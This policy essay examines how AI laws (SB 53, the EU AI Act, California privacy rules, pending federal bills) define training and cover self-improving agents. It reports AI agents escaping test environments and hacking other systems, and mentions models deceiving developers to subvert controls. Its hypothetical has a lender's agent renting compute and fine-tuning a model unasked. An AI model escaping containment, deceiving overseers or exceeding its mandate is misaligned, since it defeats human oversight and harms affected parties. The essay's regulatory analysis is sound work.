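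In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it. A sharp threshold and a measurement this uncertain will produce such disputes even when everyone is acting in good faith.

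Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to them on its own. SB 53 gives such plans some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. This requirement covers a company's threshold only if the company includes it in its framework, which the company can also revise.

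### What the definitions cover

| What the agent does | Do weights change? | Effect on the training count in FLOP | CPPA's definition of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its scaffold | No | None | Arguable, because a "technology" may learn |
| Finds a better training algorithm | Only when someone trains a model with it | None, or a lower count | One example fits closely |
| Trains a successor | Yes | Adds the final run; experiments are doubtful | Fits |

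Rewriting a scaffold fits no parameters, so the records that the agent learns from are not training data under the AI Act. SB 53's compute total also includes "other material modifications" to a foundation model, but new tools and prompts could hardly count as modifications of the *model*. Counting the computation would add little to the total anyway. If spent entirely on input at $3 per million tokens, the $22,000 cost of a Darwin Gödel Machine run would buy about 7.3 billion tokens. A dense model with 10¹² weights would need about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to process them, less than a six-thousandth of SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold.

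Algorithm discovery closely fits an example in California's privacy rules, "improving the algorithm that determines how a machine-learning model learns". But the CPPA's risk assessments apply to the processing of personal information, which a search for faster matrix multiplication doesn't use.

A better algorithm can also bring a model below a statute's compute threshold. Suppose a developer planned a run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an agent found a method that needs 2% fewer operations for the same result. The run would then take 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and produce the same model without crossing the threshold. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement would not lower the FLOP count if it only rearranged the same operations to run faster.

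When an agent trains a successor, the final run counts like any other training run, but the experiments before it may not. An agent that trains 1,000 trial models at 10²³ FLOP each uses 10²⁶ FLOP before the final run starts. SB 53's total must include the original run and later modifications, and discarded trial models are neither. The words "shall include" leave some room to count more, but a developer would have little reason to do so.

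### Who "initiated the training"

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, applies to a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. An agent isn't a person in law, so if an agent starts a training run, either someone else counts as having initiated it under the statute or no one does.

This difficulty is mostly theoretical at the largest scale. If a company's agent starts a run on the company's chips, the company has used the computing power, just as if an employee had started the run. A run above 10²⁶ FLOP also costs something like $100 million, so the company would notice it. The word "intends" could still delay a duty. A person who "intends to use" enough computing power already qualifies, but it is hard to say what a company intends when its agent has drafted a plan that no employee has read.

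An agent could plausibly train a model without anyone noticing if the run is small. Suppose a lender in California and Germany uses a tool to decide loan applications. An analyst gives an agent a company card with a $500 limit, access to old files, and a single instruction to raise the tool's score at predicting who repays. The agent rewrites the prompts, but the score stalls. It then rents eight chips, downloads an open model with 70 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 400,000 loan files (200 million tokens). This takes 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁸ = 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is perhaps ten hours of computing and costs about $230. The agent puts the new model into the tool, and the analyst sees a higher score.

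The lender is most naturally seen as the person who trained the model. Contract law attributes an electronic agent's deals to whoever uses it, and the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the customer's tool. The loan files are training data under the AI Act, whose definition doesn't mention who fits the model. The lender also remains responsible under the GDPR because it decided why to process the files, even though the agent chose the method.

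Rules that depend on intention are harder to apply. The CPPA's training provision applies only if the business *intends* to train technology for significant decisions, and the lender intended only a better score. California could argue that anyone who gives an agent 400,000 files and a budget accepts the obvious ways of using them, but accepting a use is weaker than intending it. The lender needs a risk assessment for the tool either way, but the existing one would describe a model that the tool no longer runs.

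The AI Act gives the opposite result on the same facts. A substantial modification must be unforeseen, so the agent's unexpected retraining helps to satisfy the definition. If the retraining affects compliance, the lender takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system, which start in December 2027, even though nobody at the company decided to retrain the model. The lender would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, because the retraining used 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less than a third of the compute used to train such a model.

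Colorado's "knows or should know" standard seems easier to apply to agents than either test, because a court can ask what a careful company would have checked.

The cloud provider supplied the chips but did not train anything, and renting eight chips for ten hours would not look unusual. The identity checks in BIS's cloud rule, which never took effect, would matter most if the agent had opened the account itself with invented details. The lender's card would then be the only link to a person, and there would be no link if the agent paid with prepaid credit.

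The developer of the open model has the strongest defence. Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's guidelines attribute a change made on somebody else's behalf to the original developer, and the agent was working for the lender. The defence is less secure if the same company also sells and hosts the agent, because it then controls the software that decided to fine-tune and could have required approval before any training run. None of these definitions gives the agent's seller a role as such, and Christina Lee thinks the law of agency overlooks this kind of influence by sellers.

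### Use before release

Many duties begin only when a company offers its model to others. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a frontier model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place them on the market. China's Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

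This timing is awkward for self-improving agents, because the developer is the first to use a new model. The evidence on acceleration partly depends on models that nobody outside the developer could see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, and that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

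California's law does cover internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Because these duties depend on use, they cover an agent that rewrites its scaffold around a frozen frontier model, even though every definition based on weights leaves that agent out. The duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only to risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

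The AI Act is less clear. One recital exempts a provider's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. Anthropic's research agents help build what it sells, so they probably would not qualify. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's relevant obligations, and Article 55 requires their providers to assess risks from development as well as use. But recitals are not legally binding, and a company that never places a model on the market is arguably not a provider. The Commission's view that a model's lifecycle starts at pre-training helps mainly with models that the company eventually releases.

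The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans formal investigations as early as that month.

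The exemption in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development activity on a system or model before its release. It would therefore protect a test of an unreleased model much better than a test of one that customers already use. The article excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this includes an agent running on somebody else's servers. The companies would answer that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape does not count. That reading fits the text but has a strange result, since the Act would cover a careful field trial but not an accidental one. The exemption also leaves other EU law in place, including the rules on attacks against computer systems, although those usually require intent.

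California's reporting duty might miss the same events. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or a catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an agent hacked a company's servers during a security test without deceiving or injuring anyone, the hack would probably not qualify.

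### Attribution or a duty on automated research

Lawyers who think existing law is sufficient have a reasonable case. Courts have long held people responsible for what their tools and employees do, and several definitions already allow for delegation. SB 53 covers a person who only "initiated" training, and the AI Act's definition of a provider includes a company that *has* a model developed. On this view, the lender's case needs no new law. Judges would only have to reject the excuse that the agent did it, much as a tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot. A special category for agent-started training might help companies avoid responsibility by suggesting that such runs were not fully theirs.

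However, attribution works best after something has gone wrong. A duty to assess risk before training starts is of little use if the responsible person learns of the training only afterward. Updating the American definitions would also be slow. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers, and replaced it with annual recommendations to the legislature.

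The rival view is that the duty should apply to automated research itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its next generation could outpace people's ability to control it, and recommended embedding outside evaluators in the leading laboratories. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's unredacted findings. Bobadilla-Suarez would have auditors track changes to the scaffold. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside assessment is feasible, at least if the company is willing.

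The hard part is defining what triggers the duty. Almost every software firm now uses AI to write code, so a duty triggered by "AI-assisted research" would reach thousands of companies whose work poses no unusual danger. A test based on pace, like Anthropic's, would be narrower, but a company facing penalties would pick the analysis that gave 1.1 and its regulator would pick the one that gave 2.9. Limiting the duty to the largest developers would make it manageable, but it would miss people who rent a capable model and evolve its scaffold, which took two weeks and $22,000 in 2025.

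## How drafters can allow for new techniques

Any trigger for automated research and any lasting definition of training would have to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. The usual advice to drafters is to keep technology out of the wording. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) traces this principle, technology neutrality, to a 2002 EU directive on telecommunications. A neutral law regulates what a technology does and leaves the means open. An emissions trading system, for example, encourages factories to emit less carbon and lets each one decide how.

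### The argument for neutral wording

The argument has two premises: named techniques go out of date, and effects do not. A definition should therefore describe an effect.

The autodialler and Utah's "asymmetric cryptosystem" support the first premise, but mechanisms become outdated at very different speeds. Engineers have fitted parameters to data since the first neural networks of the 1950s, so a definition like the AI Act's would have described neural network training for about 70 years. Its weakness now is that it leaves out some techniques.

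The second premise holds for signing a document or hearing a voice, which people experience in much the same way whatever the equipment. It holds less well for AI safety. A model that finds flaws in software is a serious threat when only attackers have one, but much less of a threat once defenders have used a similar model to fix the flaws, even though its ability hasn't changed.

The conclusion also assumes that somebody can recognise the effect in time. A cloned voice is audible as soon as the call starts, but the effects of a training run appear during or after the run. A duty to assess risk *before* training therefore has to be triggered by something visible earlier, such as a planned amount of computation, a budget or a contract for chips, and these are means rather than effects. Neutral wording can express the law's purpose and help judges interpret it, but it can't easily specify when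 the duty begins.

### Objections to neutrality

Paul Ohm, writing about surveillance law in 2010, defended specific wording because it forces legislatures to reconsider the law. If a statute lets the police tap telephones and people move to another medium, the police have to ask elected representatives for a new power. A technology-neutral statute would extend the power without a vote. In AI law, a definition limited to fitting parameters would similarly send the question of scaffolds back to the legislature. But legislatures often don't respond, and Congress never repaired the 180-day email rule. Outdated wording also has a different effect in a safety law, where it leaves companies with too few duties rather than leaving the police with too little power.

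Brad Greenberg argued in a 2015 article on technology neutrality that neutral words hide the assumptions of the people who chose them. For example, American copyright owners control the transmission of a programme to the public "by means of any device or process". Congress wrote this neutral provision in 1976 thinking of broadcasters and cable companies, whose signals reach many homes at once. A company called Aereo gave each customer a separate tiny antenna and a separate recording, then argued that every transmission was private because it reached only one person. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, six to three, largely because its service resembled cable television.

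Compute thresholds are based on a similar assumption, that customers share one model. If a company gave a million customers their own copies and updated each copy every night, it could argue that it had a million lightly trained models. The phrase "the computation used to train the model" does not address that argument.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar of law and technology, has asked which institutions can respond when technology changes. In 2007 she identified four problems, which Ojanen uses. A new technology may need new rules, leave people unsure how old rules apply, make those rules cover too much or too little, or make them obsolete. Better wording helps mainly with uncertainty and scope. It doesn't help with a rule like the 180-day one, which everybody understood but only Congress could change.

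The AI Act is a partial test of technological neutrality. The Commission based its 2021 proposal on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have, so lawmakers later added separate rules for such models. Ojanen analysed nine policy documents, including the final Act, and concluded that such departures from neutrality significantly improved the Act's scope and its chances of lasting. Ojanen seems right about scope, since the original text would have missed the most important models or covered them awkwardly. The claim about durability is only a prediction, because much of the Act did not yet apply when the article appeared.

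The same article distinguishes two meanings of "future-proof". Some people want a law that keeps applying to new technology, and others want one that doesn't obstruct it. Both groups call for neutral wording, the first to extend regulation and the second to limit it.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against trying to write durable AI statutes. The article describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press through comic books to ChatGPT. It argues that general law on fraud, injury and contract can handle most new technology, and that legislators cannot predict a technology's development well enough to write good rules for it. Early rules may favour large companies, which have the most influence over their content, and agencies find such rules hard to revise.

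Several cases fit this view. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without any AI statute, and a phrase written in 1991 was broad enough to cover cloned voices. But general law mostly provides a remedy only after someone has been hurt and can show who did it. Someone whose medical records went into a model's weights would rarely find out, so they would have no evidence to take to court. Disclosure duties are meant to produce that evidence. Dickinson's argument is therefore stronger against detailed rules on how to build a model than against disclosure rules.

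### A functional core with examples

Drafters can state a function and add a non-exhaustive list of examples. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses this method to set when a developer must publish a new transparency report on a model. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July.

The July text requires a report when a developer deploys a frontier model that is new or has undergone a "substantial modification". That means a significant change in how the model is deployed, "such as" allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding a feature. The change must also make an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The words "such as" leave room for new techniques. A developer that let its model search a large document collection or direct other agents would be adding a feature, even if the drafters had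 not thought of that use.

Examples can also narrow the words around them. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), prosecutors used a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to charge a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard. The Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four, although a fish is plainly a tangible object. The lead opinion reasoned that the neighbouring words limited the phrase to objects that store information.

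In the FRONTIER Act, the general words and the examples all concern deployment. If a developer used reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking, then offered the result through the same interface under the same name, the model would have changed, but its deployment arguably wouldn't have. A regulator could argue that this is a new model, which needs a report anyway, but the bill doesn't define when an updated model becomes a new one. The last condition is also circular, because a developer has to know whether a change needs an assessment to know whether it is the kind of change that needs one. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria, which could settle both points.

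The bill also uses this term in its count of training computation, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". The definition doesn't work there, because it covers releasing a model's weights, which takes no training computation. California leaves its term "material modifications" undefined, which is vaguer but avoids this problem.

The definition of "model" changed as well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, defined an AI model as a set of weights "calculated through a machine learning process on training data", which excludes an agent's tools and prompts. The July bill borrows the meaning of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which describes a "machine-based system". A scaffold is arguably part of a system, so rewriting one might now modify the "model". It is unclear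 whether the drafters intended this or just wanted a definition that Congress had already approved.

### Capability tests

Drafters can also base a rule on what a model can do, regardless of how it gained those abilities. The AI Act does this for systemic risk, since its compute threshold creates only a presumption of "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An annex lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model, including test results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of business customers.

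Because this test compares a model with the best ones available, a model can stop being covered without changing. If the best models complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks this year and 90% next year, a model that scores 60% matches them now but won't next year. It will still be just as useful to a criminal whose targets haven't improved their defences.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 instead used a fixed comparison, covering models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would keep dangerous models from falling outside the law, but the law would also cover more ordinary developers each year as they caught up with the 2024 standard. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

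Testing for a specific danger, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon, avoids both kinds of drift, but developers have to run the test to find out whether they are covered. Requiring everyone to test would waste the time of many people whose modifications are harmless. The result also depends on how hard the developer tries, because the same model can score far higher in a better scaffold, and a developer that would rather not be covered has little reason to look for one.

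For these reasons, drafters tend to combine capability tests with other criteria. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define frontier models by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue and research spending, and would exempt small companies. If a company had to meet all the thresholds rather than only some, a model that took little computation, such as one distilled from a larger model, would not be covered however well it performed on evaluations. The evaluations could only exempt models that met all the other thresholds.

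### Re-evaluation after a change

Developers can also commit to reassessing a model when it changes. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, takes this approach for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code reports to the AI Office on why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report when it has reason to believe a change has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools, more computation per answer, and changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

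Of the provisions discussed so far, this one comes closest to covering every technique. A new scaffold, a longer input limit and a larger reasoning budget can all count, without anyone having to decide what "training" means. The code can also be more detailed than the Act because the Commission can revise it without new legislation. A predetermined change plan for a medical device instead specifies in advance which changes need no new review.

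The weakness is that the company decides when the trigger applies. A reasonable engineer could regard each of ten small improvements as immaterial, and the six-monthly update is the main protection against that. The company may also know nothing about a customer's scaffold or a modified copy of its open weights. The code partly deals with this by asking developers to test models with the kind of effort a capable attacker would make, but it is voluntary and Meta declined to sign.

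### Delegated updating

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. It uses a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it. Updating a threshold can therefore take months, whereas the Act took more than three years to pass.

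The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Under the bill, the thresholds should capture the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and nobody else, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

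Those instructions conflict with the Under Secretary's power, which only allows raising the threshold. Suppose the efficiency of training algorithms triples every year, as in Cotra's example. After two years, a model that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes a ninth as much, about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the older model was dangerous enough to cover, the new one is too, and the Under Secretary would need to lower the threshold. Allowing only increases would protect developers from an overeager regulator, but it would also prevent the Under Secretary from adjusting the threshold for the kind of progress the bill mentions. The Under Secretary also couldn't start counting computation used after training, since the power covers only the size of the threshold, not which computation counts toward it.

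California delegated less. Annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology replaced the attorney general's power over SB 53's definitions. The recommendations will start by 1 January 2027, and the legislature can ignore them. This keeps elected representatives in control and gives companies a stable rule, but each update needs a new bill. Ojanen sees the same tension in Europe, where keeping a law current often means handing political choices to technical bodies.

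American agencies also have reason to want express powers because courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear word. A regulator with authority to set a number is in a much safer position than one that has to stretch the meaning of "training". Even with that authority, revision may be slow. Dickinson describes how procedural burdens have led agencies to avoid making formal rules and rely on guidance, which is easier to issue and harder for the public to challenge.

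### Duties based on size or spending

A trigger can depend on the company instead of the technique. The FRONTIER Act's July text has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None; the company must have trained a frontier model or started to | Transparency and incident reports |
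| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework and annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

The spending test works well with new techniques because it counts money spent on "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". A company that moved its budget from pre-training to scaffolds would stay in the same tier. Accountants can check the figure without knowing how a model learns. However, the tiers apply only to frontier developers, a status that still depends on training computation. A firm that spent $2 billion improving scaffolds around rented models would have no duties under these tiers.

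The bill also leaves a gap because a developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to count as large. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training, used the results only for its own research and sold nothing would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft applied a revenue test even to the basic category, so the July version is somewhat better in this respect.

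Rules based on companies also depend on which entities count as part of the company. The July text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that covers a grandparent company but not a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A developer could put its revenue in one company and its training in a directly owned subsidiary, then claim that neither meets both the revenue and training tests. A judge would probably want to avoid this result, but the drafters could have prevented it by adding "directly or indirectly", as California's definition does.

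Drafters also have to choose which kinds of company to cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute, points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 also covered auditors and providers of computing power. A cloud provider can provide useful information about a developer that hasn't reported anything, but it knows little about what its customers are doing, as with the lender's agent that rented eight chips.

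### Review and expiry dates

Expiry dates apply Ohm's idea deliberately, since they force the legislature to decide again even if the technology hasn't changed. Drafters can attach one to a single power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90 days, and renewing a final order would require a fresh finding.

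An expiry date can also make a political compromise easier. The June draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, so a state that disliked the federal rules would at least have known when it could act again.

Legislatures often renew such provisions out of habit, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review. Congress put time limits on several surveillance powers created after the attacks of 2001, extended them repeatedly, and then let three lapse in March 2020 when it couldn't agree on terms. Letting an AI safety duty lapse by accident would be worse than keeping an outdated definition. It is safer to keep the old definition in force until the legislature replaces it, and to require a named body to publish an assessment of it by a fixed day. This puts less pressure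 on the legislature to act than an expiry date does.

### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer has its original Republican co-lead. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican.

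| Bill | What brings the main duty into effect | Technique it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Training computation, then company revenue and spending | A capable model that took little computation |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, which needs prior approval | An agent that the developer uses internally |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Changes made by a customer after release |

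If a regulator must approve a model before release, nobody has to decide whether its latest improvement counts as training, because the regulator examines the finished product. But approval comes too late if the danger lies in what the developer does with the model before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before internal use, with government evaluators working inside the companies. That would cover an agent that improves the next model, whether by training or by rewriting code.

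The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address self-improvement directly. Limits on inputs, such as chips or computation, would be easier to enforce. The drafters care about capability growth, but METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much with the method that companies would probably dispute any measured rate.

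Another part of the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and this part needs no definition of training. If an agent damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital wouldn't have to show whether the agent learned its methods from weights, notes or a prompt. This is closer to the general law that Dickinson favours, though it works through a new statute. It would still leave disputes about which developer is responsible when one company trained the model and another built the agent.

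The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as designed to adapt as technology changes, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. In that time, developers might replace the techniques a regulator was writing tests for, so the power to revise the tests would matter as much as their first version.

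### Two sample definitions

A trial run shows how these choices work together. Suppose a company sells a general assistant to businesses, and a legislature wants to impose two duties on it. The first is to test the system again for dangerous abilities before anyone uses a changed version. Its trigger could read:

> A "significant change" is any change to an AI system, including its weights, instructions, tools, software or stored information, that a careful developer would expect to make the system much better at tasks that could cause mass harm. Changes since the last assessment count together.

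The second duty is to publish a description of the data behind the system and to tell people who ask whether it includes theirs. Its trigger could read:

> A company "builds" an AI system with data if it uses the data in a way that can affect the system's answers after the request that supplied the data has ended. Examples include adjusting weights and storing text for retrieval.

The safety definition combines a function with a list of parts, and borrows "careful developer" from the kind of standard that Colorado uses. The data definition depends on how long an influence lasts, and doesn't mention training. Now suppose five things happen:

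| Event | Safety duty | Data duty |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds 10,000 customer-support letters to a retrieval collection | Doesn't apply, correctly | Applies, correctly |
| A customer pastes in a very long prompt that overrides the model's refusals | Doesn't apply; misses a danger | Doesn't apply, correctly |
| The company uses reinforcement fine-tuning on spreadsheet tasks, and the model unexpectedly becomes willing to help with attacks | Doesn't apply; misses a danger | Applies, but covers too much |
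| Twenty small updates each add half a point to the model's score on a hacking test | Applies, but late | Applies, correctly |
| An agent rewrites its own scaffold after studying records of failed tasks | Applies, but would also cover harmless rewrites | Applies, but covers too much |

Both definitions handle retrieval properly on the facts given, but each has a gap if the facts change. If the 10,000 documents were manuals for attacking networks and a customer added them, the safety duty wouldn't cover the change, because the customer isn't a covered developer. If the assistant fetched a person's web page for every question and stored nothing, the data duty wouldn't apply, even though the person's information would shape answers every day. The drafter could add live sources to the examples, but then the company would have to describe most of the web.

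The safety definition doesn't cover the long prompt because nobody changed the system. The system already had the ability, but the company's tests missed it. If "change" included a customer's input, every message would require a new assessment. It is better to keep the definition as it is and require each assessment to include long prompts.

A trigger that depends on what the developer expects can miss harmful effects of reinforcement fine-tuning. A careful developer wouldn't expect spreadsheet practice to weaken a model's refusals, and *Emergent Misalignment* reported results that its researchers might not have predicted either. The drafter could cover any further training, whatever the developer expected, but this would bring back a trigger based on technique and cover thousands of harmless updates. Running inexpensive standard tests after every update, with a full assessment only if a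 result changes, would cost less than fully assessing every update and would catch some of the unexpected effects.

The data definition, by contrast, covers too much of the same event. The company may have used 500 task descriptions and 80 million attempts that the model wrote. All of them affected the weights, so the company must describe them all, although nobody outside it has an interest in most of the attempts. Limiting the definition to data that came from other people, or that reproduces such data, would remove the excess. But the company would then have to check whether any attempt repeated a customer's records, which is hard to do well at that scale.

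The rule that counts changes together works for the twenty updates, provided that the company can measure their effect. Suppose the hacking test has 400 tasks and the model solves about half. The difference between two test scores then varies by chance by roughly 3.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), so the company could not reliably detect a gain of half a point. After all twenty updates the gain is ten points, almost three times the random variation, and the company should notice it. To detect a single half-point gain with similar tests, it would need about 80,000 tasks. The phrase "since the last assessment" also creates a loophole, because a company could restart the count at zero by running a quick assessment after the tenth update. A better version would always compare the system with the one first released.

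The safety definition covers the scaffold rewrite only because its list mentions software, which definitions based on weights leave out. But including software makes the definition broad. A better tool for editing files makes an agent better at all programming, including writing malicious programs, so an agent that rewrote its tools every hour could need a full assessment every hour. The legislature could let the company have the rewriting process assessed once, as with a medical device's change plan, and require the system to be reassessed every six months regardless. Problems would be detected somewhat later, but the company could budget for the assessments.

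Under the data definition, the records that guided the rewrite count as data behind the system. This is reasonable if the agent copied a customer's template into its new code, but excessive if a record showed only that the file viewer crashed on long documents. The definition can't easily separate these cases because both records affected later answers, so the drafter would again have to ask whether anything from the customer remains in the result.

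If a legislature merged the definitions to save effort, the support letters would require tests for mass harm, and a new file editor would require a public description of its data. Still, neither duty would apply to the long prompt.
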